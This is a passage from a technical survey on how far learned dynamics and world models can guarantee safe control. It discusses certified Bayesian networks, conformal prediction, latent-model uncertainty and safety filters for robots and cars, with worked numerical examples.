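A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every setting of its weights, so one can calculate the probability that a predicted trajectory stays safe. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) compute a lower bound on the probability that the trajectory reaches a goal within N steps and avoids unsafe states on the way.

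The calculation runs backwards from the last step. It divides the states into cells and gives the cells in the goal a bound of 1 and all others a bound of 0. To find the bound for a cell one step earlier, the algorithm takes a target value v, the highest bound among nearby cells at the next step. It then draws weights from the posterior and widens each draw into a small box of weights. Interval arithmetic gives a region that must contain the next state for every state in the cell, every weight in the box and all noise within a set limit. This step adapts a technique that Wicker and others published in 2020 for single predictions. If every cell that the region touches has a bound of at least v, the algorithm keeps the box. The cell's new bound is

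v × 0.99ⁿ × (posterior probability of all the boxes kept),

where n is the number of state coordinates and 0.99 is the chance that the noise in one coordinate stays within its limit. With v = 0.95, two coordinates and boxes that hold 90% of the posterior probability, the bound is 0.84.

The factor 0.99ⁿ applies again at every step, so with three coordinates the bound can't exceed 0.97 one step from the goal or 0.74 ten steps from it, however good the model is. A stricter noise limit would raise these ceilings but also enlarge the regions that the algorithm has to check.

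For starting states close to the goal, the bound for a simulated hovercraft was 0.67, although all 100 simulated trajectories succeeded. Wicker and colleagues then trained the controller to raise the bound, which reached 0.97. For a sliding puck, the same training raised the bound from 0.44 to 0.96 and the simulated success rate from 0.74 to 0.99, so it improved the controller as well as the certificate. Sometimes the bound gives no information, as it did directly behind an obstacle, where it was zero although simulated pucks reached the goal from there.

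The multi-step results are for small systems such as these, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Wicker and colleagues also tested a simulated car with 25 coordinates, but only for a single step, and they checked only whether the action moves the car away from its goal. They reduced the number of cells by not dividing coordinates that don't matter for safety, such as the direction of a sensor. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), leaves the standard reinforcement learning environments to future work.

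The more basic limit is that the certified probability describes the learned model. If the posterior puts 99% of its probability on weights that predict a safe stop, the certified probability can be close to 0.99 even if the car is about to brake on ice. Wicker and colleagues say that their bounds hold only for the specific trained network, since a different approximation of the posterior gives different probabilities. They used a variational method, which can severely understate uncertainty, as the example with the front and rear brakes showed. Comparing the bound with simulations doesn't test whether the model's uncertainty is accurate, because the network also generated the simulated trajectories.

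The calculation also treats the weights as freshly drawn at every step, although the real car has one fixed set of dynamics. In the gentle braking example, each step's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Suppose the car crashes if it loses 1 m/s less than predicted over 16 steps. The chance of a crash is about 0.6% if the weights are redrawn at each step, because the errors partly cancel, but about 27% if the same error persists throughout. So even an exact posterior under a correct prior would not make the certified number a lower bound on the real car's chance of staying safe.

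The table lists what is proved and what is assumed for each method. The uniform error bound is proved only for methods that use a GP.

| Method and model | Proved step | Assumed step |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov method with a GP | The uniform error bound, and safety from it | A suitable kernel, a norm bound, the noise scale, Lipschitz constants, a safe initial policy |
| Lyapunov method with any other model | Safety, if the uniform error bound holds | The uniform error bound itself, Lipschitz constants, a safe initial policy |
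| H-UCRL with a GP | The average loss of reward per episode shrinks to zero | A suitable kernel, a norm bound, the noise scale, Lipschitz constants |
| H-UCRL with an ensemble | A limit on lost reward that depends on I_T | The uniform error bound, and slow growth of I_T |
| UPSi, theory | Reachable sets contain the true state, once the noise limits are added in full | No bias and no understated noise in the certain set, known limits on rates of change |
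| UPSi, benchmarks | None | The simplifications replace the conditions of the theorem |
| Certified Bayesian network | A lower bound on the model's own probability of reaching the goal safely | The posterior describes the real system, and errors at successive steps are independent |

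## Can checking against held-out data supply the missing guarantee?

Even where no theorem bounds a neural network's error, engineers can measure it on transitions held out from training. Statistical methods turn those measurements into intervals for new predictions. The basic methods work for any model and need neither a kernel nor a Lipschitz constant, but they guarantee only that the intervals contain the true outcome at the chosen rate on average.

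### Correcting the stated probabilities

*Recalibration* is an early method of this kind. Malik and colleagues train the dynamics model on part of the recorded transitions and use the rest to fit a small correction, the recalibrator, which learns how often the real outcome fell below each quantile the model predicted. If the next speed fell below the predicted 90% quantile only 80% of the time, the recalibrator relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. The planner uses the corrected distribution. The agent refits the model and the recalibrator after each round of new data.

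One of their tests was stock control for perishable goods, based on sales records for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network predicted demand and a planner chose each day's order. The cost was the number of units that spoiled plus the number of units that customers wanted but the shop didn't have. Without recalibration, the planner ordered too little, so 3,148 units spoiled and 17,358 were missing. With it, 7,466 spoiled and 9,327 were missing. The total cost fell by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793. (Malik and colleagues' text gives 14%, which doesn't match their own figures.)

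The shop is an easy case because its orders have little effect on how much customers want to buy. Its planner therefore can't steer the system into situations where the forecast is bad, as a car's planner can. The recalibrated probabilities are also guaranteed to be correct only as the amount of data grows without limit, and a safety argument needs a guarantee that holds for the data the engineers have.

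### From held-out errors to an interval

*Conformal prediction* provides such a statement for any number of data points. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, explain its most common form, *split* conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Give each of N held-out transitions a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the difference between the predicted and the actual speed.
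3. Choose a miss rate α, sort the scores, and take the one in place k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. Widen every new prediction by that score in both directions.

With 100 transitions and a miss rate of 5%, k is 95.95 rounded up, so the engineer uses the 96th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 m/s and the model predicts a speed of 6 m/s, the interval runs from 5.6 to 6.4 m/s. The theorem is

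P(the interval contains the true next state) ≥ 1 − α.

Its one condition is *exchangeability*, meaning that the new transition and the held-out ones are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy it. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it is among the 96 smallest with probability 96/101, or 95.05%. This holds whatever the model's quality, so even a model that always predicts a speed of zero gets valid intervals, though they are too wide to use.

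The probability in the theorem averages over calibration sets as well as over new cases. An engineer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives intervals that are too narrow. With 100 calibration points, the real miss rate exceeds 8% for about one calibration set in eleven. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a version of the theorem that holds for the given calibration set with a stated confidence.

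### Covering a whole drive

A 50-step braking plan is safe only if the predictions hold at all 50 steps. The simplest way to get a joint miss rate of 5% is to allow each step a miss rate of 0.1%. With fewer than 999 held-out points, the required rank then exceeds the number of points, and the interval is infinite. With exactly 999, the largest error in the set determines its width. Transitions from one drive share the same brakes and weather, so the engineer generally needs 999 separate drives.

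Scoring whole runs takes fewer recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, summarise how this works for a robot that must avoid a pedestrian. The score of a recorded run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any step. If r is the conformal threshold for these scores, the pedestrian's whole path stays within r of the prediction with probability at least 1 − α. A planner that keeps its usual safety distance plus r from the predicted path is then safe for the whole run with the same probability. A miss rate of 5% needs only 19 recorded runs. But the same radius applies at every step, so the larger errors late in the run also widen the margin at the start.

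Lindemann and colleagues did early work on planning of this kind in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023). Binny and Dixit point out that such methods assume other agents don't change their behaviour in response to the robot.

### Where the average fails

The theorem, like average calibration, allows the interval to miss the true outcome on every icy stop if such stops are rare. Ideally, the guarantee would hold separately at each state and action. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can achieve this with finitely many samples unless its interval contains every possible outcome.

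Their own method, LUCCa, offers a compromise. It starts from a model that predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and its score is the distance between the actual and the predicted state, measured in predicted standard deviations. One part of the calibration data trains a decision tree that divides the states and actions into regions where the model's errors are of similar size. The other part provides a separate conformal threshold for each region. The coverage guarantee then holds within every region:

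P(the prediction set contains the next state, given that the input is in region k) ≥ 1 − α.

If the tree isolates the icy stretch, the ice gets its own wide interval. But with α = 0.1, a region needs at least nine calibration points before its threshold is finite, and the guarantee is still an average over the region. The data must also come from the environment where the robot will operate, so someone must already have driven on the ice to collect them.

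Marques and Berenson tested LUCCa on a simulated point robot in environments with patches of slippery ground, where it moved and accelerated 30% more than its model predicted. They compared it with the same planner using the model's uncorrected uncertainty, running each method 30 times in each of four environments. LUCCa collided once in 120 runs. In three of the environments, the uncorrected planner collided in 30%, 80% and 83% of its runs, although it often reached the goal faster when it didn't collide.

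The proof covers only the first step of a plan. Later steps start from predicted states, which are not exchangeable with the measured states in the calibration data. Marques and Berenson extend the proof to later steps if the model is linear, the planner fully corrects each deviation, and the system has at least as many controls as state coordinates. Their robot has four coordinates and two controls, so the extension doesn't apply, although coverage at later steps also stayed above 90% in their tests. The planner looked only eight steps ahead because LUCCa's correction compounds with each step. If the correction doubles the variance each time, the standard deviation after eight steps is 16 times its initial value.

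### Compared with the uniform error bound

Suppose a uniform error bound has a failure probability δ of 5%, and a conformal interval for whole drives has a miss rate α of 5%. The uniform bound gives a 95% chance that the error stays within the bound on every drive the car ever makes. With the conformal interval, the error leaves the interval on about 50 of every 1,000 drives. Keeping all 1,000 drives inside with 95% probability could be done by allowing each a miss rate of 0.005%, but this would take 19,999 calibration drives. Lowering δ in the GP bound is much easier, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. But the conformal guarantee also holds for dynamics that jump, and it does not require knowing the RKHS norm.

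*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) compares the two approaches on SafeOpt's problem of tuning a machine safely. Its algorithm keeps SafeOpt's GP but computes β from a running tally instead of from the norm. The tally rises sharply after each unsafe trial and falls a little after each safe one, and β grows with it. When the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may use only the settings known to be safe at the start.

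Suppose the engineer plans 20 trials, tolerates 10% of them being unsafe, and starts the tally at 0. With the update rate that Zhang and colleagues used, an unsafe trial adds 1.95 to the tally and a safe one subtracts 0.05. If the first trial is unsafe, the tally is still 1 at the twentieth, so the algorithm falls back on known settings for the rest of the run. The share of unsafe trials therefore stays within the tolerance for any function. If the safety readings are noisy, this holds with probability 1 − δ, provided the engineer can bound the tails of the noise.

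The limit applies to the total number of unsafe trials, so any particular trial can still be unsafe. A tally of 0 corresponds to β = 0, so in this example the algorithm begins by relying on the GP's mean prediction alone. Two unsafe trials in 20 are acceptable if an unsafe trial wastes an afternoon, but not if it destroys the machine. *Online* conformal methods, which adjust their intervals after each outcome, generally have the same limitation. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that these methods can adapt to arbitrary changes in the data but generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control.

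In the simulations, Zhang and colleagues allowed 20 trials, up to 10% of which could be unsafe. With the right kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best possible score, while the new algorithm reached 84.5%. When the norm bound was too small, or the kernel's length scale was three times too long, more than 10% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe. The new algorithm stayed within 10% in every case.

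### When a new policy changes the data

A uniform error bound holds whichever policy the planner picks, but a conformal interval is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. Suppose engineers calibrate a car's model on the drives of a cautious driver. Gentle stops are easy to predict, so the intervals are narrow. A planner that relies on these intervals brakes later and harder, in situations where the model is less accurate. Its stops are not exchangeable with the driver's, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

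The problem is worse when other agents react to the car. If the engineers collect new data under the new policy, the threshold changes, and the planner then changes the policy again. Binny and Dixit repeat this loop until it settles, each time deploying the current controller, recording how the agents interact, recomputing the thresholds and updating the controller. They prove that the loop converges if a change in the threshold always leads to a smaller change in the next one. If each change is at most half the previous one, a threshold that starts 2 metres from its final value is at most 25 centimetres away after three rounds. In simulations with two and three agents, their method's success rate was up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods'. But the coverage guarantee applies only to the final controller, because until the loop settles, each new controller uses a threshold calibrated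 for the previous one.

To get a guarantee for every controller along the way, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin to the threshold before each update. The margin equals a sensitivity constant times the size of the change in the policy. The constant bounds how far the other agents' paths can move when the robot's actions change. With this margin, the new policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, and this holds with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data. The confidence requirement also raises the number of runs needed, which by their formula is about 600 under each policy when α and δ are both 5%.

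The constant comes from Lipschitz constants for the robot and for the other agents. An engineer therefore has to assume a limit on how sharply a pedestrian reacts to a car, even if they chose conformal prediction to avoid such assumptions.

The size of the margin depends on the new policy, which in turn depends on the margin. One of their two solutions assumes that a change in the radius changes the other agents' paths by at most κ times as much. If the new threshold q is below the old radius r, the next radius is

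(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with one controlled quadcopter among five others, the initial radius was 8 metres, the first threshold was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius had shrunk to about 1 metre. The convergence theorem requires κ to be below a third, so it doesn't explain why the radius shrank here.

In a second simulation, a car had to pass a pedestrian who moved away from it, while the model for predicting the pedestrian ignored the car. The target was 90% coverage, and each policy was run 1,000 times. The method with the margin kept its coverage at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. A version that recalibrated without the margin covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 and almost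 no coverage. The quadcopter test doesn't show the same need for a margin, because all the methods avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the lack of collisions to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid them.

Two 2026 papers also limit the effect of a policy update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* carries safety guarantees from one policy to the next for controllers built on Lyapunov functions and on barrier functions, which mark the edge of the safe set. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses sensitivity bounds for groups of agents that compute their thresholds together.

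*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about how the world reacts. The agent doesn't know what an action will lead to, but it knows how likely each policy is to choose that action. It can therefore estimate a new policy's risk from a safe policy's data by weighting each recorded action by the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the safe policy's. If the safe policy brakes hard at 10% of stops and the new one at 50%, each recorded hard stop counts five times.

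Estimating the risk of many policies this way and choosing the boldest that looks safe would run into the winner's curse. Prinster and colleagues instead put a cap on the ratio. With a cap of 2, the new policy's share of hard stops falls from 50% to 20%, or 29% after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm starts with a cap so low that the policy is almost the safe one, and raises it until the estimated loss would exceed the tolerance α. The estimate includes a worst-case allowance for the next, unseen case. They prove that

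expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes when one calibration point is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The theorem takes ε as given and assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. The share of invalid proposals rose above 80% without the cap but stayed near the chosen tolerance with it. For tolerances above 0.6, the search also found slightly better sequences with the cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials. None of the main experiments involved controlling a moving system.

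Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data, and is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of situations doesn't change. A car's situation is its state, which depends on its earlier actions, so a new policy changes that distribution. An engineer could treat a whole drive as a single action, but then the drive's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities of choosing the recorded action. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose that action at each of 50 steps, the drive gets a weight of about 117, and a few such drives can determine the whole estimate.

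## Do uncertainty estimates survive in large latent and video world models?

Conformal prediction needs a measured outcome to compare with each prediction. A robot that relies on a camera records images, not states. Its world model therefore has to learn a state from those images, and any uncertainty estimate describes that learned state rather than distances and speeds.

### Prediction in a learned space

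A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which don't matter for driving. A *latent world model* compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and makes its predictions there. An *encoder* computes the latent state z from the latest image and a memory of earlier ones. The *latent dynamics* predict the next z from the current one and the action. A *decoder* turns z back into an image, and a small network predicts the reward. The most common design is the *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), which the Dreamer family of reinforcement learning agents uses.

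The model is trained to decode images that resemble the real ones and to predict, before each image arrives, the z that the encoder will compute from it. The loss measures the mismatch between the predicted and encoded z with the *KL divergence*, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. During a rollout, the dynamics model receives no images.

This changes what uncertainty means in two ways. First, the data never contain the true state. If water on the road doesn't show up in the image, the model has the same problem as a car that measures its distance to the wall but not its speed. Second, the model's errors have no physical units. If an engineer divided every latent value by ten and refitted the dynamics, an ensemble's disagreement would shrink tenfold without the predictions improving.

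Training can also cause feature collapse, because the encoder can reduce the mismatch by discarding whatever is hard to predict. A thin film of water changes few pixels, so discarding it hardly affects the decoded image. Wet and dry roads then have the same latent states, and every dynamics network fitted to them will predict the same stopping distance on both. Converting a latent error into metres requires a limit on this collapse, which training does not provide.

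Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, show that latent distances can be misleading. They built safety filters that plan for the worst next z within a calibrated distance of the prediction, and tested them on a simulated car seen through images. When the car's steering randomly reversed, the filter using straight-line distance classified 79% of the safe states as unsafe. When random pushes moved the car, it classified 25% of the unsafe states as safe. Using the KL divergence instead reduced these error rates to 4% and 7%.

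### What cheaper ensembles cost

Training five copies of a large world model takes five times as much computation as training one, so researchers look for substitutes. Suppose a dynamics network has a shared body (the *backbone*) of 10 million weights and an output part (the *head*) of 1 million, and that computation is proportional to the number of weights used.

| Method | What varies between predictions | Numbers stored | Computation per prediction |
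|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Nothing | 11 million | 1× |
| Full ensemble of 5 | All the weights | 55 million | 5× |
| 5 heads on one backbone | The heads | 15 million | 1.4× |
| Bayesian last layer with 1,000 features | The last layer's weights | 12 million | 1.1× |
| Dropout, 10 passes | Which units are switched off | 11 million | 10× |
| Low-rank ensemble of 5 | A rescaling of each weight matrix | 11.1 million | 5× |
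| Epinet, 10 draws | The random input of a small added network | 11.5 million | 1.5× |

The members of a *low-rank ensemble* share every weight matrix, but each member scales the rows and columns by its own factors. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, each member adds only 2,000 factors. An *epinet* is a small network, here with half a million weights, that takes the backbone's features and a random vector and adds a correction to the prediction. Training makes the corrected prediction fit the data whichever random vector is drawn, so the corrections agree where data are plentiful. Their spread where data are scarce serves as the epistemic uncertainty.

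The three methods that need the least compute are vulnerable to feature collapse because they all use the same backbone features. Dropout and low-rank ensembles also vary the inner layers, but they need several full passes. Many latent world models instead train a handful of small separate networks to predict the next z. The main model generates the rollout, and the small networks are used only to estimate uncertainty from their disagreement. Because they share one encoder, none of them can detect differences between inputs that the encoder discards.

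Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested uncertainty estimation methods on four latent world models, two recurrent and two based on transformers. They started rollouts from real states, replaced the agent's actions with random ones, and divided the resulting uncertainty by its value under the original actions. A ratio of 1 means the estimate didn't respond. Over 16 combinations of model and task, the median ratio was 1.04 for an ensemble of small latent predictors, about 1.0 for dropout and 0.9 for a Laplace approximation, the last two with 20 passes each. The Laplace estimate fell with random actions in 10 of the 16 combinations.

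The ratio is a crude measure, because a rise of 4% could be easy to detect if the estimate normally varies by only 1%. Random actions may also be more familiar to the model than they seem, since agents tend to act almost randomly early in training. But a second test gave a similar result. After training in a maze, Wen and colleagues opened a sealed door to a new room whose walls had familiar textures, and measured how well each estimate separated the new room from the old ones. Even an ensemble of DreamerV3 models, which took three times the compute of a single model, scored 0.21, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze.

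Wen and colleagues' own evidential method did best in both tests, and its uncertainty rose by at least 15% in all 16 combinations. As with other evidential networks, the size of the estimate depends on a penalty weight, so the method is better suited to ranking situations than to measuring errors.

A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as saving computation during training. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses one to train a model of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The model has five heads on a shared recurrent backbone. It takes 45 measurements and 12 controls as input instead of images, so its errors are easy to measure. Training usually runs the model 32 steps ahead and compares every step with recorded data, but the later steps add almost nothing to training while the model is still inaccurate. The method therefore stops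 a batch of rollouts once the heads' average disagreement exceeds a threshold, but never before the fourth step. The threshold is the typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase.

| Length of training rollouts | Rollout steps computed | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| 8 after the warm-up | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
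| Stopped by uncertainty | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The uncertainty rule needed 72% fewer rollout steps than training with full 32-step rollouts. A fixed length of 8 steps cut the total by 66%, so most of the reduction comes from simply using shorter rollouts. The uncertainty rule was more accurate over long horizons, with 15% lower error than the fixed length.

Zymla and colleagues also tried dropout with ten passes. The same rule gave a threshold of 0.083 when they switched off 10% of the units and 0.385 when they switched off 80%. This nearly fivefold difference suggests that the dropout rate largely determines the reported uncertainty, although a network with most of its units off may also predict worse. At the lower rates, most rollouts stopped at the fourth step.

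### Uncertainty that falls while the error grows

Stopping a rollout at high uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty is high when the rollout goes wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this for RSSMs in *Biased Dreams*, using four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained five models per task from different random seeds. Each model had an ensemble of five small networks that predict the next z.

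Berger and colleagues measured the real error by adding a decoder that estimates the body's position from z and running the same actions in the simulator. For each model, they picked the ten states where the ensemble disagreed least and the ten where it disagreed most, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. From the familiar states, the position error grew while the disagreement stayed low. From the unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high and soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error kept growing. When the encoder received a real image at every step, the predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

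They attribute this to rollouts drifting towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. In a two-dimensional projection of the latent states, a rollout from an unfamiliar state joined the paths that were common in training. For comparison, they ran an ensemble that predicts the measured state of HalfCheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with high uncertainty.

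An ensemble can be right about each step but wrong about the rollout. For example, let x be a car's distance from its usual path. Suppose small deviations halve at every step, but a large one starts a skid and grows by 10% per step. The ensemble has seen only small deviations, so it predicts 0.5x everywhere, and its disagreement is 0.1x. From x = 4, it predicts a deviation of 0.125 after five steps, but the true deviation is 6.4. Its disagreement has meanwhile fallen from 0.4 to about 0.01. That low disagreement is reasonable at x = 0.125, where the data determine what happens next, but the car is actually at x = 6.4.

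The reachable sets of Koller and colleagues would avoid this mistake because they carry the first step's error forward into every later step. But a set whose growth rate came from the learned dynamics would shrink in this example, because those dynamics halve every deviation.

Another remedy is to accumulate uncertainty along the rollout. Wen and colleagues multiply the trust of each step, which is roughly one minus its uncertainty. On one task, discarding the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest accumulated trust removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when using each step's own uncertainty. However, discarding the latest steps worked about as well, because errors grow with depth anyway. Among steps at the same depth, accumulated trust still removed up to 23% of the error. Accumulation keeps the early warning but doesn't match the size of the error. In the skid example,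 the disagreements over five steps add up to 0.78, while the error is 6.3.

The drift also affects rewards. Berger and colleagues ran rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per model and found that the predicted rewards were systematically higher than the simulator's rewards for the same actions. The familiar regions are probably the ones where a trained agent does well, so a rollout that drifts there from a bad state predicts too much reward. A planner that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty would not correct this, because the estimated uncertainty is also low in those regions.

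Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation because the projection is only qualitative, and they have no formal account of it. They suspect that the drift comes from how such models learn their latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix it, but they haven't tested either idea. The study covers only RSSMs. They also chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement there was extreme, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This selection effect could explain part of the fall in uncertainty but not the growing error.

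Some agents already rely on the assumption questioned in the study. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DreamerV3 that flags imagined steps with unusually high disagreement and discards a rollout if a large enough share of its steps is flagged. If the required share is half and disagreement is high for only the first 3 of 15 steps, the filter keeps a rollout that has drifted. The agent, which also receives a bonus for exploring uncertain states, earned 476 points in a driving simulator, against 375 for plain DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449), although it drove further.

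### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, had already seen a similar drift. They simulated a car whose training images never showed it entering a certain forbidden zone. When a rollout entered the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore counts an unfamiliar transition as a failure in its own right, like a collision. It gives every imagined step a safety margin

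min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

Here ℓ(z) is the output of a classifier trained on labelled failures, and it is positive for safe states. The uncertainty u compares the disagreement among an ensemble of small latent predictors with the noise they predict. The margin is negative if u exceeds the threshold ε, and κ is a positive scaling constant. The filter uses these margins to learn a value V(z), roughly the lowest margin the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action from z onwards. If the proposed action leads to a state with V near or below zero, a backup policy takes over.

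Seo and colleagues calibrate ε on held-out recordings. For each recording, they find the level that all but a small share of its uncertainties stay below, then use a conformal ranking of these levels to set ε. This guarantees that a new recording from the same source will rarely trigger the filter, which limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions that go undetected. They have no examples of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on, and they say the filter doesn't guarantee zero failures.

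They could compute the truly safe states for the simulated car. When the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 lowered the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. In a harder simulated task, a robot arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 test runs per filter.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
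|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the plain variance of the predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but a fifth of the runs still failed. Using the plain variance prevented slightly more failures but left many runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They trained the model on 720 recordings and then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe had fewer failures than the filter that covers only known failures.

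Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that rely on the assumption they question, but they didn't test it. I think their finding only partly weakens UNISafe. In the rollouts from unfamiliar states, the uncertainty was high at the start. V records the lowest margin along each rollout, so an early spike counts even if the uncertainty falls afterwards. With ε = 0.3, the skid example fails the check at its first step. During operation, the filter also starts from a new image each time and predicts only one step before it reads V. Spikes far in the future count less because the formula for V includes a discount factor.

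The rollouts from familiar states are a bigger problem for the filter. Their error grew without a spike in u, so no threshold would have caught it. The filter learns V from imagined futures, and V may be too optimistic for the same reason as the predicted rewards. Small departures from familiar states, each below ε, can also add up. Seo and colleagues concede that the predictions can be wrong even in familiar regions. Their test on the car compared V with the ground truth and found few errors, but that system has only three state coordinates.

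Seo and Bajcsy's later filter counters the optimism by computing V under the worst next z in its calibrated set. It also requires the imagined states to look familiar. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another while the block's mass and friction varied unseen. Without a filter, 54% of the runs failed, and a filter that used the average prediction didn't lower that rate. The worst-case filter lowered it to 19%. Without the familiarity requirement, the worst-case predictions became so implausible that the robot never completed the task. In a test with a real arm that served fried eggs from a spatula, failures fell from 44% to 13%.

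Calibration guarantees that the z computed from the next image falls inside the set with a chosen probability. This guarantee covers friction that isn't visible in the image if the held-out recordings contain the same variation. But it applies to the encoder's output, so it doesn't bound the physical error. Like other conformal guarantees, it may also fail once the filter changes which situations the robot encounters.

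### Video models

World models have become much larger. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes OpenAI's video generator Sora, DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2. Many video generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it over many passes.

Ensembles take a lot of compute for large latent and video world models. If each predicted step takes 30 passes through the network, a planner that makes 16,000 predictions per decision needs 480,000 passes, and an ensemble of five needs 2.4 million. Generating several videos from different noise takes less compute, but their spread doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that has never seen ice may show a car on ice stopping in every video.

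The real error is also harder to measure, because pixel comparisons can mislead in both directions. Repainting a wall changes all its pixels but not its position. In Wen and colleagues' maze, the new room looked so much like the old ones that image reconstruction error scored between 0.05 and 0.09 at telling them apart, far worse than chance. A safety argument needs an error in metres. In a simulator, engineers can read the true positions, as Berger and colleagues did. For real video, they need another system to estimate positions from images, which introduces its own errors.

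The studies that compare epistemic uncertainty with real outcomes used smaller-scale models. Berger, Seo, Wen and their colleagues all tested models trained for a single task, maze or game. Wen and colleagues tested the most varied set, four models that include two transformers but no general-purpose video model. Berger and colleagues trained each of their models on a million simulator steps, and each of their agents controlled one simulated body.

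## Do the assumptions hold in rich environments?

The most complete safety proofs are for small systems such as a pendulum, which has two state coordinates and one control, and nothing near it reacts to what it does. A simulated running robot has 17 coordinates and feet that hit the ground, and a household robot also meets people and objects that its engineers didn't anticipate. In these richer settings, some of the assumptions are harder to satisfy and others are false.

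### Grids and data in many dimensions

The Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues needs a grid with a point within distance τ of every state. They measure distance in the *1-norm*, the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. Suppose each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and τ = 0.04. With one coordinate, each grid point covers an interval of length 0.08, so 25 points are enough. With four coordinates, an evenly spaced grid can allow a difference of at most 0.01 in each, which takes 100 points per coordinate and 10⁸ in all. A computer that checks a billion points per second would finish in a tenth of a second.

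With 12 coordinates, like the drone in the UPSi experiments, the grid needs 300 points per coordinate, or about 5 × 10²⁹ in all. The same computer would take about 17 trillion years. Other arrangements use fewer points, but all need at least 3 × 10²⁵, which would still take 900 million years. The method also needs a goal state to return to, and a task like tidying a kitchen doesn't have an obvious one.

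Controllers that check only the states in their current plan avoid the grid, but they still depend on β, which contains the maximum information gain γ, and γ also grows with the number of inputs. The safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues doesn't limit how fast γ grows, but their proof that learning ends with a nearly optimal policy requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of measurements N. The cube appears because the number of episodes in the proof scales with β⁴γ, and β² grows in proportion to γ.

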